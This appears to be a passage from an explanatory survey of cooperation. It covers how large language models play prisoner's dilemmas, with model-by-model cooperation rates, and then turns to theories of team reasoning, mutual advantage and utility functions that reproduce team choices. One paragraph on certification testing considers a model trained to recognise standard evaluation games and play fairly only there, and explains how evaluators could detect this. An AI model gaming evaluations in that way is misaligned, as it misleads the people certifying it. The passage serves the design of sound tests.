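Repeated games show how models react to a partner's behaviour. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it after the defection. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the opponent would do, it defected in every round, as a purely self-interested player would, so its response to the defection may not reflect a strong reciprocity term.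 When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating. GPT-4 also coordinated poorly in a game where each player preferred a different joint outcome and its partner alternated between the two.

### Newer models do not behave alike

The largest comparison so far, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers 25 models from seven developers. Across its cooperation games, which include several prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. The table shows how five of the models responded to their opponent's previous move.

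| Model | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly returned cooperation and punished defection, while the GPT-5 models defected almost regardless of their opponent. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent), which no reciprocity model in the previous section predicts. The overall rates are only roughly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 played against fixed strategies and the other four also played against language models.

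Nobody can reward or punish what a player does in the last of ten rounds, so cooperation in that round is harder to explain as self-interest. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation was probably a means to higher earnings. A designer who looked only at the average over all ten rounds would miss this difference.

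A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the old one. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, though it was 48 per cent for the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models also differ in the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing sum or pass. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took the money at most stages, whereas GPT-5.1 always passed in one of the game's two versions.

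### Preferences, wording or memory

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas but in 8 per cent of rounds in the 25-model comparison. The second figure comes from a mixture of games with different payoffs, opponents and instructions, most of them ten rounds long, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, anyone who saw only one of them would badly misjudge the model.

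Wording is one possible cause. When Akata and colleagues changed the order and labels of the options, the cover story and the units of payment, GPT-4 almost always remained unforgiving. This is good evidence against wording as the cause, but only for one model in one game. The 25-model comparison randomised the labels and order of the options, but it didn't test other cover stories or goals on a large scale, and its frontier models completed only one trial per condition.

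Models may also repeat answers learned from their training data, which contain many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model that has learned to defect or cooperate in this game can do so without weighing the payoffs. Experimenters can check for this by changing the payoffs until the familiar answer no longer makes sense. In the laboratory example, where tidying takes 4 points of effort and brings each researcher 3, a player tidies if w, the weight on the colleague's payoff, is above 1/4. If the effort rises to 5, they tidy only if w is above 2/5. A model with a stable weight should therefore stop tidying once the effort passes a certain level. At 7, two researchers who both tidy end with 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by going home. A model that still tidies then is probably repeating a learned response, unless it gives its partner's payoff more weight than its own. At an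 effort of 2, even a selfish player gains by tidying, so a model that still defects may also be repeating one.

Chen and colleagues want evaluators to build such variations into a formal test before developers deploy a model in markets or organisations. The evaluator would estimate the model's social preference weights in standard games, then check whether those weights predict its choices with payoffs, descriptions and settings that the developer hasn't seen. A developer could try to cheat by training a model to recognise the standard games and play them fairly, but the evaluator would detect this if the model played fairly regardless of the payoffs.

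Abels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They estimated weights first from 15 sets of one-sided choices, including the Equality Equivalence Test, and then from three games: a public goods game, a game in which the players risk losing money if they contribute too little, and one in which they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. In the one-sided choices, all three models put about equal weight on their own payoff and the other party's. In every game, their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The researchers had told the models what rule the partner would follow, so low expectations of the partner can't explain the difference. Predictions from the one-sided choices consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves.

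Estimates from one of the three games were still somewhat useful for predicting choices in the others, so the models' behaviour wasn't arbitrary. But the predictions also used each model's estimated precision and habits, so the weights may account for only part of their accuracy. Instructions also had a large effect. When Abels and colleagues told the models what to care about, the estimated weights broadly matched the instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game with a risk of loss and 0.42 in the game with a shared stock.

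The safest measurement for a designer is therefore one that resembles the intended task and gives the model the same instructions it will have in use. Chen and colleagues would limit any certificate to a particular model version, set of instructions, tools and field of use, and require a new test when any of these changes.

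## Team reasoning: asking what we should do

Putting weight on other people's payoffs makes no difference in Hi-Lo, because the players already agree about the value of every outcome. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi and 1 if both choose Lo. The difficulty is getting from that agreement to a choice.

### Why best replies don't lead to Hi

Let p be one player's estimate of the probability that the other will choose Hi. Hi then yields 2p on average and Lo yields 1 − p, so Hi is the best reply if p is above 1/3. That threshold seems low, but the player still needs a reason to put p above it. A rational partner's choice depends on what the partner expects, which depends on what the partner thinks the player expects, and so on. At every level, expecting the other to choose an option supports choosing it too. If each player is certain that the other will choose Lo, neither makes a mistake by choosing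 Lo, because it is the best reply and both expectations turn out to be correct.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the game, showed that people are good at coordinating on whatever stands out, and (Hi, Hi) stands out because it pays the most. But as Gold and Colman explain, noticing that a combination is salient doesn't give a player a reason to do their part in it. They have one only if they expect the other player to act on the same feature, and the other player faces the same question. Salience may help explain how people coordinate, but it doesn't show that choosing Hi is rational.

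The principle of indifference sets p at 1/2 when there is no evidence either way. This is the same as the coin-toss argument, and it also fails because a rational partner can follow the same principle.

In their work on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added an axiom that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists. The axiom yields Hi, but only by assuming what needed explaining, and they considered it a temporary workaround. Harsanyi later gave it up because of Aumann's argument that a promise to hunt the stag gives the other player no assurance.

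### The procedure

A team reasoner approaches Hi-Lo in four steps:

1. Identify the group that faces the problem, which here consists of the two players.
2. Rank the combinations of actions by how good they are for the group. (Hi, Hi) is worth 2, (Lo, Lo) is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth 0.
3. Find the best combination, (Hi, Hi).
4. Do one's own part in it by choosing Hi.

Gold and Sugden write this as an argument with explicit premises. Let S be a group, U a function that gives each combination of the members' actions its value to the group, and A one such combination. Suppose it is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S, that every member wants U to be as large as possible, and that A alone maximises U. They conclude that each member should choose their part of A. Identifying with a group here means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.

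None of the premises is a prediction of what the other player will do. Each player can work out that the other will choose Hi, but only as a result of the argument, so the argument avoids the regress of expectations. As Duijf notes in *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning*, the Hi-Lo finding can therefore count both against payoff transformations and in favour of team reasoning. However, the argument yields no conclusion if two combinations tie for best.

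In a group of one, team reasoning is ordinary individual reasoning. With two members, individual and team reasoning can conflict. In the laboratory example, each researcher can correctly conclude both "I should go home" and "We should not both go home". Gold and Sugden consider both arguments valid but say their premises about who is acting are incompatible. A person may feel drawn to both arguments. Instrumental reasoning, which finds the best means to a given end, can't determine which one to follow, because it has to start from an agent with an end.

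The game theorist Ken Binmore, who counts everything that motivates a player as part of the payoffs, called the case for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Gold and Sugden accept his account of rationality but not his assumption that only individuals can be agents. The payoffs in the table show what the researchers want when each acts as an individual, but the two may want something else as members of a group.

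Step 4 is also open to dispute. Michael Bacharach, the economist who developed one of the two main theories of team reasoning, thought it followed from logic. On his view, a walker who believes that she and the person coming towards her should both keep left is committed to keeping left herself. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, acknowledges that not everyone accepts this rule but replies that theories of individual choice have the same gap. A student who decides on Monday to revise on Friday still needs a reason on Friday to do what is best for the whole week.

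Team reasoning also helps explain what it means to act together. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, describe two people who want the same resource. One always demands all of it, and the other, knowing this, always backs down to avoid a damaging fight. This is a Nash equilibrium, and each person correctly predicts the other's action, but they aren't acting together as two people singing a duet are. According to Gold and Sugden, the difference is in the reasoning that led to the actions. This reasoning need not be conscious. Karpus and Gold suggest treating team reasoning as a description of the goal and logic of a decision that leaves open how the brain carries it out.

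### From moral philosophy to game theory

The philosopher David Hodgson used Hi-Lo in 1967 to argue that act and rule utilitarianism differ. Act utilitarians do whatever has the best consequences given what others do, so two of them who expect Lo from each other will choose Lo. Rule utilitarians follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, so they choose Hi. In 1980 Donald Regan proposed that people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results they can, given how those who aren't cooperating behave. Margaret Gilbert and Susan Hurley each published accounts of group agency in 1989. The economist Robert Sugden presented a theory of team reasoning in 1993, and Bacharach's version appeared in a 1999 paper and a posthumous book in 2006.

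### How people come to identify with a group

Bacharach regarded group identification as a psychological process that people don't control. He called the concepts someone uses to think about a situation their frame, and argued that people can reason as a team only if their frame includes "we". He compared this to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. People can likewise see a prisoner's dilemma as a problem "for me" or a problem "for us", which would explain why cooperating seems obviously right to some people and defecting seems just as obviously right to others.

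Bacharach thought that a game's payoffs influence which frame comes to mind. People are more likely to think in terms of "we" if the game has an equilibrium, such as (Lo, Lo) or mutual defection, that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. They are less likely to do so if one player could gain by double-crossing a partner who cooperates. A prisoner's dilemma has both features, whereas Hi-Lo and Aumann's Stag Hunt have only the first. Belonging to the same social category, sharing a common fate or meeting face to face may also encourage people to identify with a group.

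Karpus and Gold describe a simpler predictor by Zizzo and Tan, which is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes. This correlation is 1 in Hi-Lo, about −0.3 in the Stag Hunt and −0.6 in the laboratory example. Measures of this kind predict cooperation in some two-player games, but they don't reflect the size of the stakes. Dividing every payoff in Hi-Lo by 100 leaves the correlation at 1, even though the players then have little to gain by coordinating. Bacharach thought the size of the possible gain mattered.

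Sugden holds that people choose whether to reason as a team. They must see the problem as one for the group and then decide to endorse team reasoning. Gold illustrates these steps with a shopper buying an orange, who may not notice the country of origin on the label, may notice it but consider it irrelevant, or may consider it relevant and still not act on it. Similarly, someone may notice that they could treat a task as joint but decide not to. Sugden would attribute that outcome to a decision, rather than to psychology as Bacharach would.

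Gilbert holds that people form a group by openly committing themselves to one another, which obliges them to do their part. She might regard the question "Would you like to dance?" as the first step towards such a commitment. For Bacharach, the question is a way to bring "we" into the other person's frame.

### What the team tries to achieve

Team reasoners also need a team objective, a ranking of outcomes on the group's behalf. Bacharach placed few restrictions on it. He expected teams to prefer any outcome that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and to follow principles of fairness, but he offered both as hypotheses to test. He also wanted to explain why members of nationalist movements sacrifice their lives for the cause, so he allowed objectives that leave some members worse off. His worked examples use the average of the members' payoffs, which ranks outcomes the same way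 as their sum.

Karpus and Radzvilas (2014), in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, give two examples of what is wrong with averaging the players' payoffs. The first is a prisoner's dilemma between Ann and Bob. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator gets 0, and the defector gets 3 if it is Ann or 5 if it is Bob. The average is highest when Ann cooperates and Bob defects, so a team that maximised it would ask Ann to accept 0, although she could be sure of at least 1 by defecting.

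The second example is a game of Chicken, in which Ann and Bob can end with 10/1, 4/4, 1/9 or 0/0. The outcome with the highest average payoff is 10/1. Karpus and Radzvilas doubt that people would join a team on such terms, especially with strangers. They accept that people make sacrifices for those they love, but they would include that motive in the individual payoffs before asking how the players reason.

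In *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, Karpus and Radzvilas (2017) also object that averaging players' utilities requires a common unit. In standard game theory, doubling all of a player's utilities leaves that player's preferences unchanged. But doubling Bob's utilities in the Chicken game changes the totals from 11, 8, 10 and 0 to 12, 12, 19 and 0, so the team would switch from the first outcome to the third, which favours Bob.

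In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) proposes that team members pursue their common interests instead of maximising a common utility function. He treats an outcome as mutually beneficial if each player gets more than they could have guaranteed themselves alone and needs the others' participation to get it. In the laboratory, a researcher who goes home is sure of at least 1, so joint tidying, which gives each 3, is mutually beneficial. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who chases the hare is sure of at least 7, so only hunting the stag together is mutually beneficial.

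This standard distinguishes trust from a confidence trick. Suppose that A sends B money, expecting to get so much back that B ends up worse off than before. B would disappoint A by keeping the money, but has no common interest with A in returning it. An exchange can also be cooperative when it serves both parties' self-interest. A baker who hands over a loaf and a customer who pays for it may each intend the sale to benefit both of them, even if neither could gain by cheating.

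Sugden's standard doesn't rule out (Lo, Lo). A Hi-Lo player can't guarantee more than 0, so getting 1 each also counts as mutually beneficial, and team reasoners may follow an existing convention of choosing Lo. Gold and Colman point out that this version of the theory no longer singles out the payoff-dominant outcome, which team reasoning was originally developed to do.

Karpus and Radzvilas keep the idea of mutual benefit but add a way to rank outcomes. As Karpus and Gold explain, they first rescale each player's payoffs so that the player's worst outcome is 0 and the best is 100. They then measure how far an outcome raises each player above a threshold, which can be the payoff that the player could have guaranteed alone. Only the part of the gain that everyone shares is mutual, so for each outcome x,

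mutual advantage = the smallest value of vᵢ(x) − tᵢ for any player i

where vᵢ(x) is player i's rescaled payoff and tᵢ is their rescaled threshold. The team chooses the outcome with the largest mutual advantage. In the Chicken game, each player can guarantee 1 alone.

| Outcome (Ann/Bob) | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/4 | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| 1/9 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
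| 0/0 | −10 | −11 | −11 |

The team therefore chooses 4/4, and doubling Bob's payoffs doesn't change the choice. The measure also gives an answer in the ultimatum game, where a team that adds up payoffs is indifferent between 8/2 and 5/5. The responder can guarantee 2 by accepting any offer, so the mutual advantage is 0 for 8/2 and 60 for 5/5.

The measure has drawbacks. It ignores gains that only one player receives. If both players have a threshold of 0 and the same scale, the outcomes 3/2 and 2/2 tie, so the team may choose 2/2 even though 3/2 is better for one player and no worse for the other. The results also depend on the range of possible outcomes. If Ann had a chance at a jackpot, all her other gains would shrink on the rescaled measure, which could change the team's choice even if the team would never aim for the jackpot.

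### When a partner may not join in

The procedure above assumes common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group, but Bacharach's theory also covers cases where this is uncertain. Each player has a probability ω (omega) of identifying with the group and reasoning as a team member. Team reasoners know ω and look for the best plan for the group, given that players who don't identify with the group will ignore the plan. In Gold and Sugden's version, only team reasoners know ω, because people who aren't thinking in terms of "we" can hardly estimate how many others are.

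Suppose that in Aumann's Stag Hunt the team objective is the sum of the two payoffs, and individual reasoners play safe by choosing D. The table shows what happens if the team's plan is for its members to choose C.

| Players | Probability | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two team reasoners | ω² | 18 |
| One team reasoner and one individual reasoner | 2ω(1 − ω) | 8 |
| Two individual reasoners | (1 − ω)² | 14 |

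On average, the plan yields

18ω² + 16ω(1 − ω) + 14(1 − ω)² = 14 − 12ω + 16ω²

If the members choose D instead, the total is always 14. The plan to choose C is therefore better only if 16ω² is greater than 12ω, that is, if ω is above 3/4. An individual reasoner chooses C only if the partner will do so with a probability above 7/8. When ω is 0.8, a team reasoner therefore chooses C, but an individual reasoner who gives the partner a 0.8 probability of choosing C does not.

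Team reasoners don't always cooperate more than individuals who care about the total. When ω is 1/2, the plan to choose C yields only 12, so team reasoners choose D. Now suppose that the same people reason individually but want the largest total, and that each expects a partner to choose C half the time. Choosing C yields 13 on average and choosing D yields 11, so they choose C. Each has made a best reply, but they end up with an average of 12, which is less than if they had all chosen D. Bacharach proved more generally that the best team plan is always an equilibrium for individuals who share the team's objective, but that such individuals can also have equilibria that are worse for the team.

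On the assumptions used here, either more than three quarters of players should choose C or nobody should. In Charness's experiment, 29 per cent of choices were cooperative, which fits neither prediction. Some individual reasoners must have chosen C, or players must have had different beliefs about ω. When one player sent a message first, the figure was 91 per cent. That would fit a high ω, but also any theory in which messages make people more confident in their partners.

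In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a team reasoner tidies whatever the value of ω. In the laboratory, the total is 6 if both researchers tidy, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. A plan for members to tidy gives an expected total of 2 + 4ω, which is more than 2 whenever ω is above 0. A team reasoner who is certain that the colleague will go home (ω = 0) still tidies, because this raises the total from 2 to 4. The team reasoner then ends with 0 and the colleague with 4, because the team objective counts the payoffs of everyone in the group, including people who don't identify with it.

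Exploitation of this kind depends on the payoffs. If T is 10, R is 8, P is 6 and S is 0, a player who cooperates alone lowers the total from 12 to 10, and team reasoners cooperate only if ω is above 1/2.

Bacharach accepted that team reasoners could be exploited, since they care about the result for the team. Sugden's theory rules this out because his team reasoners act on team reasoning only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group, share its objective and will do the same. Gold and Sugden compare this to signing a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. People can get this assurance from a public commitment or from long experience of a practice, such as giving directions to strangers.

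Gold and Colman suggest that, in Bacharach's model, Sugden's condition amounts to requiring that ω be 1. This protects team reasoners but can also lower their payoffs. In the Stag Hunt with ω = 0.8, members who follow the plan to choose C get 7.2 on average, compared with 7 if everyone chooses D. Sugden's team reasoners would forgo that gain because they lack assurance.

In *Team reasoning and shared intention*, Roth (2014) questions whether team reasoners are entitled to their confidence in one another. If they rely on evidence about what others will do, team reasoning starts to look like individual reasoning, since a Hi-Lo player with good evidence that the partner will choose Hi can choose Hi without team reasoning. Roth argues that team reasoning is distinct only if a person can rationally believe, without evidence, that the others are team reasoners too. On Bacharach's account, people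 who come to see a problem as "ours" also get some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This is only a partial answer, because it explains how the belief arises but not why it is justified.

### Whether it can be rational to identify with a group

Bacharach held that it is rational for people who identify with a group to do their part. Sugden treats team reasoning as something people may or may not endorse. Neither thinks instrumental rationality can require people to identify with a group. In their view, all goals belong to some agent, so one must know who the agent is before asking which choice serves its goals.

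Hurley disagreed, arguing that a theory of rational choice should also determine which of the possible agents ought to act. An individual can recognise that a group could bring about outcomes the individual prefers to anything they could achieve alone, and can choose to act as part of the group for that reason. According to Petersson, the philosopher Raimo Tuomela similarly assumed that switching between individual and collective perspectives can be a matter of rational choice.

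Gold and Colman reply that it is unclear whose goals should guide this choice. If the goals are the individual's own, Hurley needs to explain why individuals take priority once groups can be agents too. It isn't enough to say that individuals make the decisions, because strictly speaking the decision-maker is a person at a particular moment, and most people don't think that a person's momentary wishes should override their interests over time.

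Reasoning from personal goals also leads to the wrong choice in a prisoner's dilemma. If a researcher's colleague is going to tidy, the researcher gets 3 by tidying too but 4 by going home. Even in Hi-Lo, where nobody can gain by double-crossing, adopting team reasoning for personal gain helps only if the other player chooses Hi. The person therefore still needs the prediction of the other player's choice that they lacked at the start.

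Alternatively, the goals might belong to nobody in particular, as in Regan's theory, like the utilitarian goal of producing the best overall consequences. Gold and Colman object that this makes team reasoning a theory of moral choice, and that philosophers have been looking since Plato for a satisfactory account of why a rational agent must adopt moral ends. They also cite Nicholas Bardsley's observation that anyone who asks "Should I ask what I am to do, or what we are to do?" has already taken an individual's point of view.

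The philosopher David Gauthier argues that rational players must choose outcomes that are efficient and that share the gains from cooperation fairly, because people could accept this principle in a society that benefits them all. But he concedes that he has not shown why instrumental rationality requires it. Gold and Colman conclude that instrumental rationality alone cannot show that people ought to identify with a group, and that morality is the most promising basis for such an argument.

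Morality doesn't always require people to put the group first, however. According to an essay in the New Statesman (2020), a good sports team needs most of its players to give up the starring role, but people competing for a job may still look out for themselves. On the essay's account, deciding which kind of reasoning suits which situation is a substantial challenge for moral theory.

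## Whether a utility function can replace team reasoning

If some utility function led an ordinary individual reasoner to the same choices as a team reasoner, a designer could keep an agent's decision rule and change only what it maximises. Defenders of team reasoning have generally held that no credible payoff transformation can produce those choices. Duijf proves this for the familiar utility functions but finds a less familiar one that leads an individual reasoner to choose High in Hi-Lo.

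### Why the familiar utilities fail

To rule out (Low, Low), a utility function has to make a player who expects the other to play Low prefer playing High, even though High would then give both players nothing and Low would give them 1 each. Duijf proves that three families of utility functions either can't produce this preference or can do so only by giving up (High, High) as well.

Inequity aversion can't replace team reasoning in Hi-Lo because the players always receive equal payoffs, so their utilities equal their material payoffs. The proof assumes only that when two outcomes each divide the payoffs equally, a player prefers the one that gives everyone more. The relative-share and constant-elasticity formulas also satisfy this assumption.

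Under a social value orientation with weights a and b, every outcome of Hi-Lo is worth a + b times the common payoff. If a + b is positive, (Low, Low) is worth more than a mismatch and remains an equilibrium. If a + b is negative, (Low, Low) is no longer an equilibrium, but neither is (High, High), because each player wants both to get as little as possible.

To see why Rabin's model fails, suppose both players choose Low. The partner gives the player 1 and could have given 0 by switching to High. Low was the partner's only efficient option, so the partner's kindness is 0. The player then gets a utility of 1 from Low and 0 from High, and stays with Low. (High, High) doesn't affect the partner's kindness, which depends only on what the partner could have given a player who chooses Low. Duijf extends the proof to any theory in which players don't want to leave an outcome that is best for everyone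 among those they can reach when at least one player keeps the same choice.

Charness and Rabin's formula fails as well. It is a weighted average of the two players' payoffs, and a partner's misbehaviour changes only the weights. Because the two payoffs are equal here, the average stays the same.

### When it is enough to want what is best for the team

Bacharach used the term "team benefactor" for someone who adopts the team's good as their own goal but still reasons as an individual. A benefactor asks "What should I do for us?" and needs to predict the partner's choice to answer. Petersson's *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (2016) compares benefactors with team reasoners in two prisoner's dilemmas. In one, benefactors who add up the players' payoffs cooperate whatever they expect from each other, but in the other, adding up the payoffs turns the game into Hi-Lo.

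In the laboratory example, tidying always raises the total, so a benefactor tidies even if the colleague goes home. But if T is 10, R is 8, P is 6 and S is 0, the totals are 16 for mutual cooperation, 12 for mutual defection and 10 for a mismatch. A lone cooperator then lowers the total from 12 to 10, so a benefactor who expects defection will defect. Subtracting 10 from each total doesn't affect anyone's choice, and it leaves 6, 2 and 0, which are the payoffs of a Hi-Lo game.

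Gold and Colman are wrong that averaging turns their example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, into a Hi-Lo game. Mutual defection would have to remain an equilibrium, which for benefactors requires T + S to be at most 2P. The averages are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 when only one player cooperates and 1 for mutual defection, so a benefactor cooperates even if the other player is certain to defect.

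No other weight would make both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria in that example. If w is the weight on the partner's payoff, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when w is at least (T − R)/(T − S), and mutual defection is one when w is at most (P − S)/(T − S). When T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, these limits are 0.4 and 0.2. Between them, the only stable outcomes have one player cooperating and the other defecting. Both can be equilibria at the same weight only if T − R is no larger than P − S, meaning that a player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. With payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, both are equilibria for any w from 0.2 to 0.6.

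Gold claims more broadly that payoff transformations tend to leave mutual defection as an equilibrium because they reduce the appeal of outcomes in which only one player cooperates. This is true of strong inequity aversion, Rabin's reciprocity, and Cristina Bicchieri's theory of norms, in which people prefer to follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it. But a benefactor, who adds up the players' payoffs, may prefer cooperating alone to mutual defection. Cooperation in a typical prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence for team reasoning, since benefactors would cooperate too. Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt, and dilemmas in which a lone cooperator lowers the total payoff distinguish team reasoners from benefactors more sharply.

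Petersson argues that the difference lies in the standpoint from which people form their intentions, not in what they intend. In Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, each person intends that "we" do something, and that it come about partly through the other's matching intention. Two such people could both choose Low without breaking any norm of individual planning, because each is still working out what "I" should do for the group. A designer who rewards every agent with the team's total likewise builds benefactors, which reason individually about how to help the team.

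### A utility that leads to High

The utility function that succeeds in Hi-Lo adds a term for the group action in which a player takes part. Duijf calls this participatory motivation:

uᵢ = γ × mᵢ + δ × Vᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the team's result if everyone else does whatever is best for the team, given i's action. The non-negative weights γ and δ measure how much i cares about their own material payoff and about Vᵢ. In Hi-Lo, let the team's result be the payoff that each player receives. Then Vᵢ is 2 if i chooses High and 1 if i chooses Low.

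| Player's choice | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2γ + 2δ | 2δ |
| Low | δ | γ + δ |

High is always the better choice against High. It is also the better choice against Low if 2δ is greater than γ + δ, that is, if δ is greater than γ. (High, High) is then the only equilibrium. For example, if γ is 1 and δ is 2, choosing High against Low has a utility of 4 and choosing Low has a utility of 3, even though High earns nothing against Low.

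This utility depends on how an outcome came about. Both kinds of mismatch give both players a payoff of zero, but a player values having done their part in (High, High) more than having done their part in (Low, Low). None of the distributive formulas can represent that difference.

If the team's result in the laboratory example is the sum of the two payoffs, the best total possible is 6 when a researcher tidies and 4 when that researcher goes home. Tidying lowers the researcher's own payoff by 1 whatever the colleague does, so it is the better choice if 2δ is greater than γ. This threshold depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best totals are 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium if δ is greater than 2γ. If δ is between γ and 2γ, one player cooperates and the other defects.

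Duijf's general theorem covers every game in which all the players belong to the team and one combination of actions is uniquely best for it. If γ is 0 and δ is positive, that combination is the only equilibrium. The proof is that a player can keep the team's best result possible only by doing their part, so doing it has a higher utility than any other action, whatever the others do.

### Does imitation count as replacement?

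Andrew Colman, the psychologist who wrote with Gold on payoff-dominant outcomes, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. In *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation* (2024), he replies that nobody had doubted that some transformation could imitate team reasoning. His earlier claim was about social value orientations, which do fail to imitate it in Hi-Lo.

To show how little imitation proves, Colman offers a recipe that works for any theory. Suppose a theory predicts that players will choose the combination s\*. Replace the material payoffs with

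uᵢ = 1 if every player does their part in s\*, and 0 otherwise

No player can then do better by departing from the theory's prediction. Psychologically, the players want the predicted outcome and regard all others as equally bad. The same method would also reproduce a theory in which everyone chooses Low, and it would be strange to say that such a theory was "really" this payoff transformation.

Colman mistakenly states in his theorem that (High, High) becomes the only Nash equilibrium of Hi-Lo. (Low, Low) is still one by the usual definition, because a player who alone switches to High gets 0 before and after. High is never worse than Low, but it isn't always better. Giving each player 1 for doing their own part, whatever the others do, repairs the result by making High strictly better, so the general point stands.

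Colman also objects that the transformation leaves out the change of agent that distinguishes team reasoning. He argues that reasoning about what "I" should do to reach my goals can't be equivalent to reasoning about what "we" should do to reach ours. He doesn't find it natural for a player who expects the other to choose High to value Low as if both had chosen Low. Because the term Vᵢ already contains the quantity that team reasoners maximise, he considers the formula a roundabout way of working back from the team's solution.

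Another objection is that if the payoffs in Hi-Lo already include everything the players care about, there is nothing left to transform, and Duijf has solved a different game. But Petersson makes a similar objection to team reasoning, which is that two people who act as one agent are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, so treating them as a team also replaces the game instead of solving it. The objection matters less to a designer, who starts from material payoffs and has to supply the utilities anyway.

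Duijf anticipates part of this reply in his original article. The most compelling argument for team reasoning had been that it predicts High in Hi-Lo and explains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but a utility function that makes the same predictions has the same support. Telling the two apart therefore requires evidence beyond choices, such as beliefs and sentiments. Duijf also concedes that participatory motivation would depend on team reasoning if people can arrive at the team's ranking only that way. He hopes to compare the theories more rigorously, not to reduce one to the other.

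Colman is right that matching choices don't make two theories the same, but his recipe is a much weaker theory than Duijf's formula. The recipe works only if the answer to each game is already known, whereas the formula calculates an answer from the team's ranking and so applies to games that nobody has yet solved. When γ is above 0, the formula's predictions also differ from those of pure team reasoning. If γ and δ are both 1 and the effort of tidying rises from 4 points to 5, tidying lowers a researcher's own payoff by 2 points and raises the best possible total by only 1, so the researcher stops tidying. A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs keeps tidying, because joint tidying still gives the largest total. An experimenter could test for this difference by observing choices alone.

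Colman's doubt about the psychology is harder to settle, but a similar way of thinking seems fairly common. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) discusses a Kantian utility, which values each action as if everyone took it. Under this utility, High is worth 2 and Low 1, whatever the partner does. Istrate cites experiments in which people judged actions by asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

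This simpler utility fails when players should choose different actions. In one of Istrate's games, two players get 10 each if both choose C and 6 each if both choose S, but if they choose differently, one gets 100 and the other 200. A Kantian player who must pick a single action picks C, so two of them get 10 each. Duijf's theorem doesn't resolve this case either if the team adds up the payoffs, because the two outcomes where the players choose differently tie for best, and team reasoners face the same tie.

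### Preferences that depend on other people's

In a standard game, each player has preferences before meeting the others. The engineer Wynn Stirling instead lets some players' preferences depend on what others prefer, so that a preference for the whole group emerges from these influences. *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) proposed the idea for artificial agents that must balance their own interests against a group's.

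They give the example of one agent who chooses the model of a car while another chooses the colour. The first may prefer a convertible if the second prefers red, and a sedan if the second prefers green. Archibald and colleagues require that group preferences come from the members and not from outside, that the order in which a modeller describes the influences makes no difference, and that no member must always sacrifice its interests to the group. They prove that utilities meeting their requirements combine in the same way as probabilities:

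joint utility of a and b = utility of a × utility of b given a

Suppose the agent who chooses the colour gives red a utility of 0.6 and green 0.4. The second agent gives a convertible a utility of 0.9 if the first favours red and 0.2 if the first favours green. A red convertible then has a joint utility of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a green one 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The convertible's overall utility is the sum of these, 0.62, which takes the first agent's preferences into account.

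In *Team agency and conditional games*, Hofmeyr and Ross (2019) argue that this framework can represent team agency more generally than Bacharach's theory does. People often act for a group without deliberating, and children as young as 14 months join in other people's projects without a reward. A theory of such behaviour shouldn't require anyone to reason as a team.

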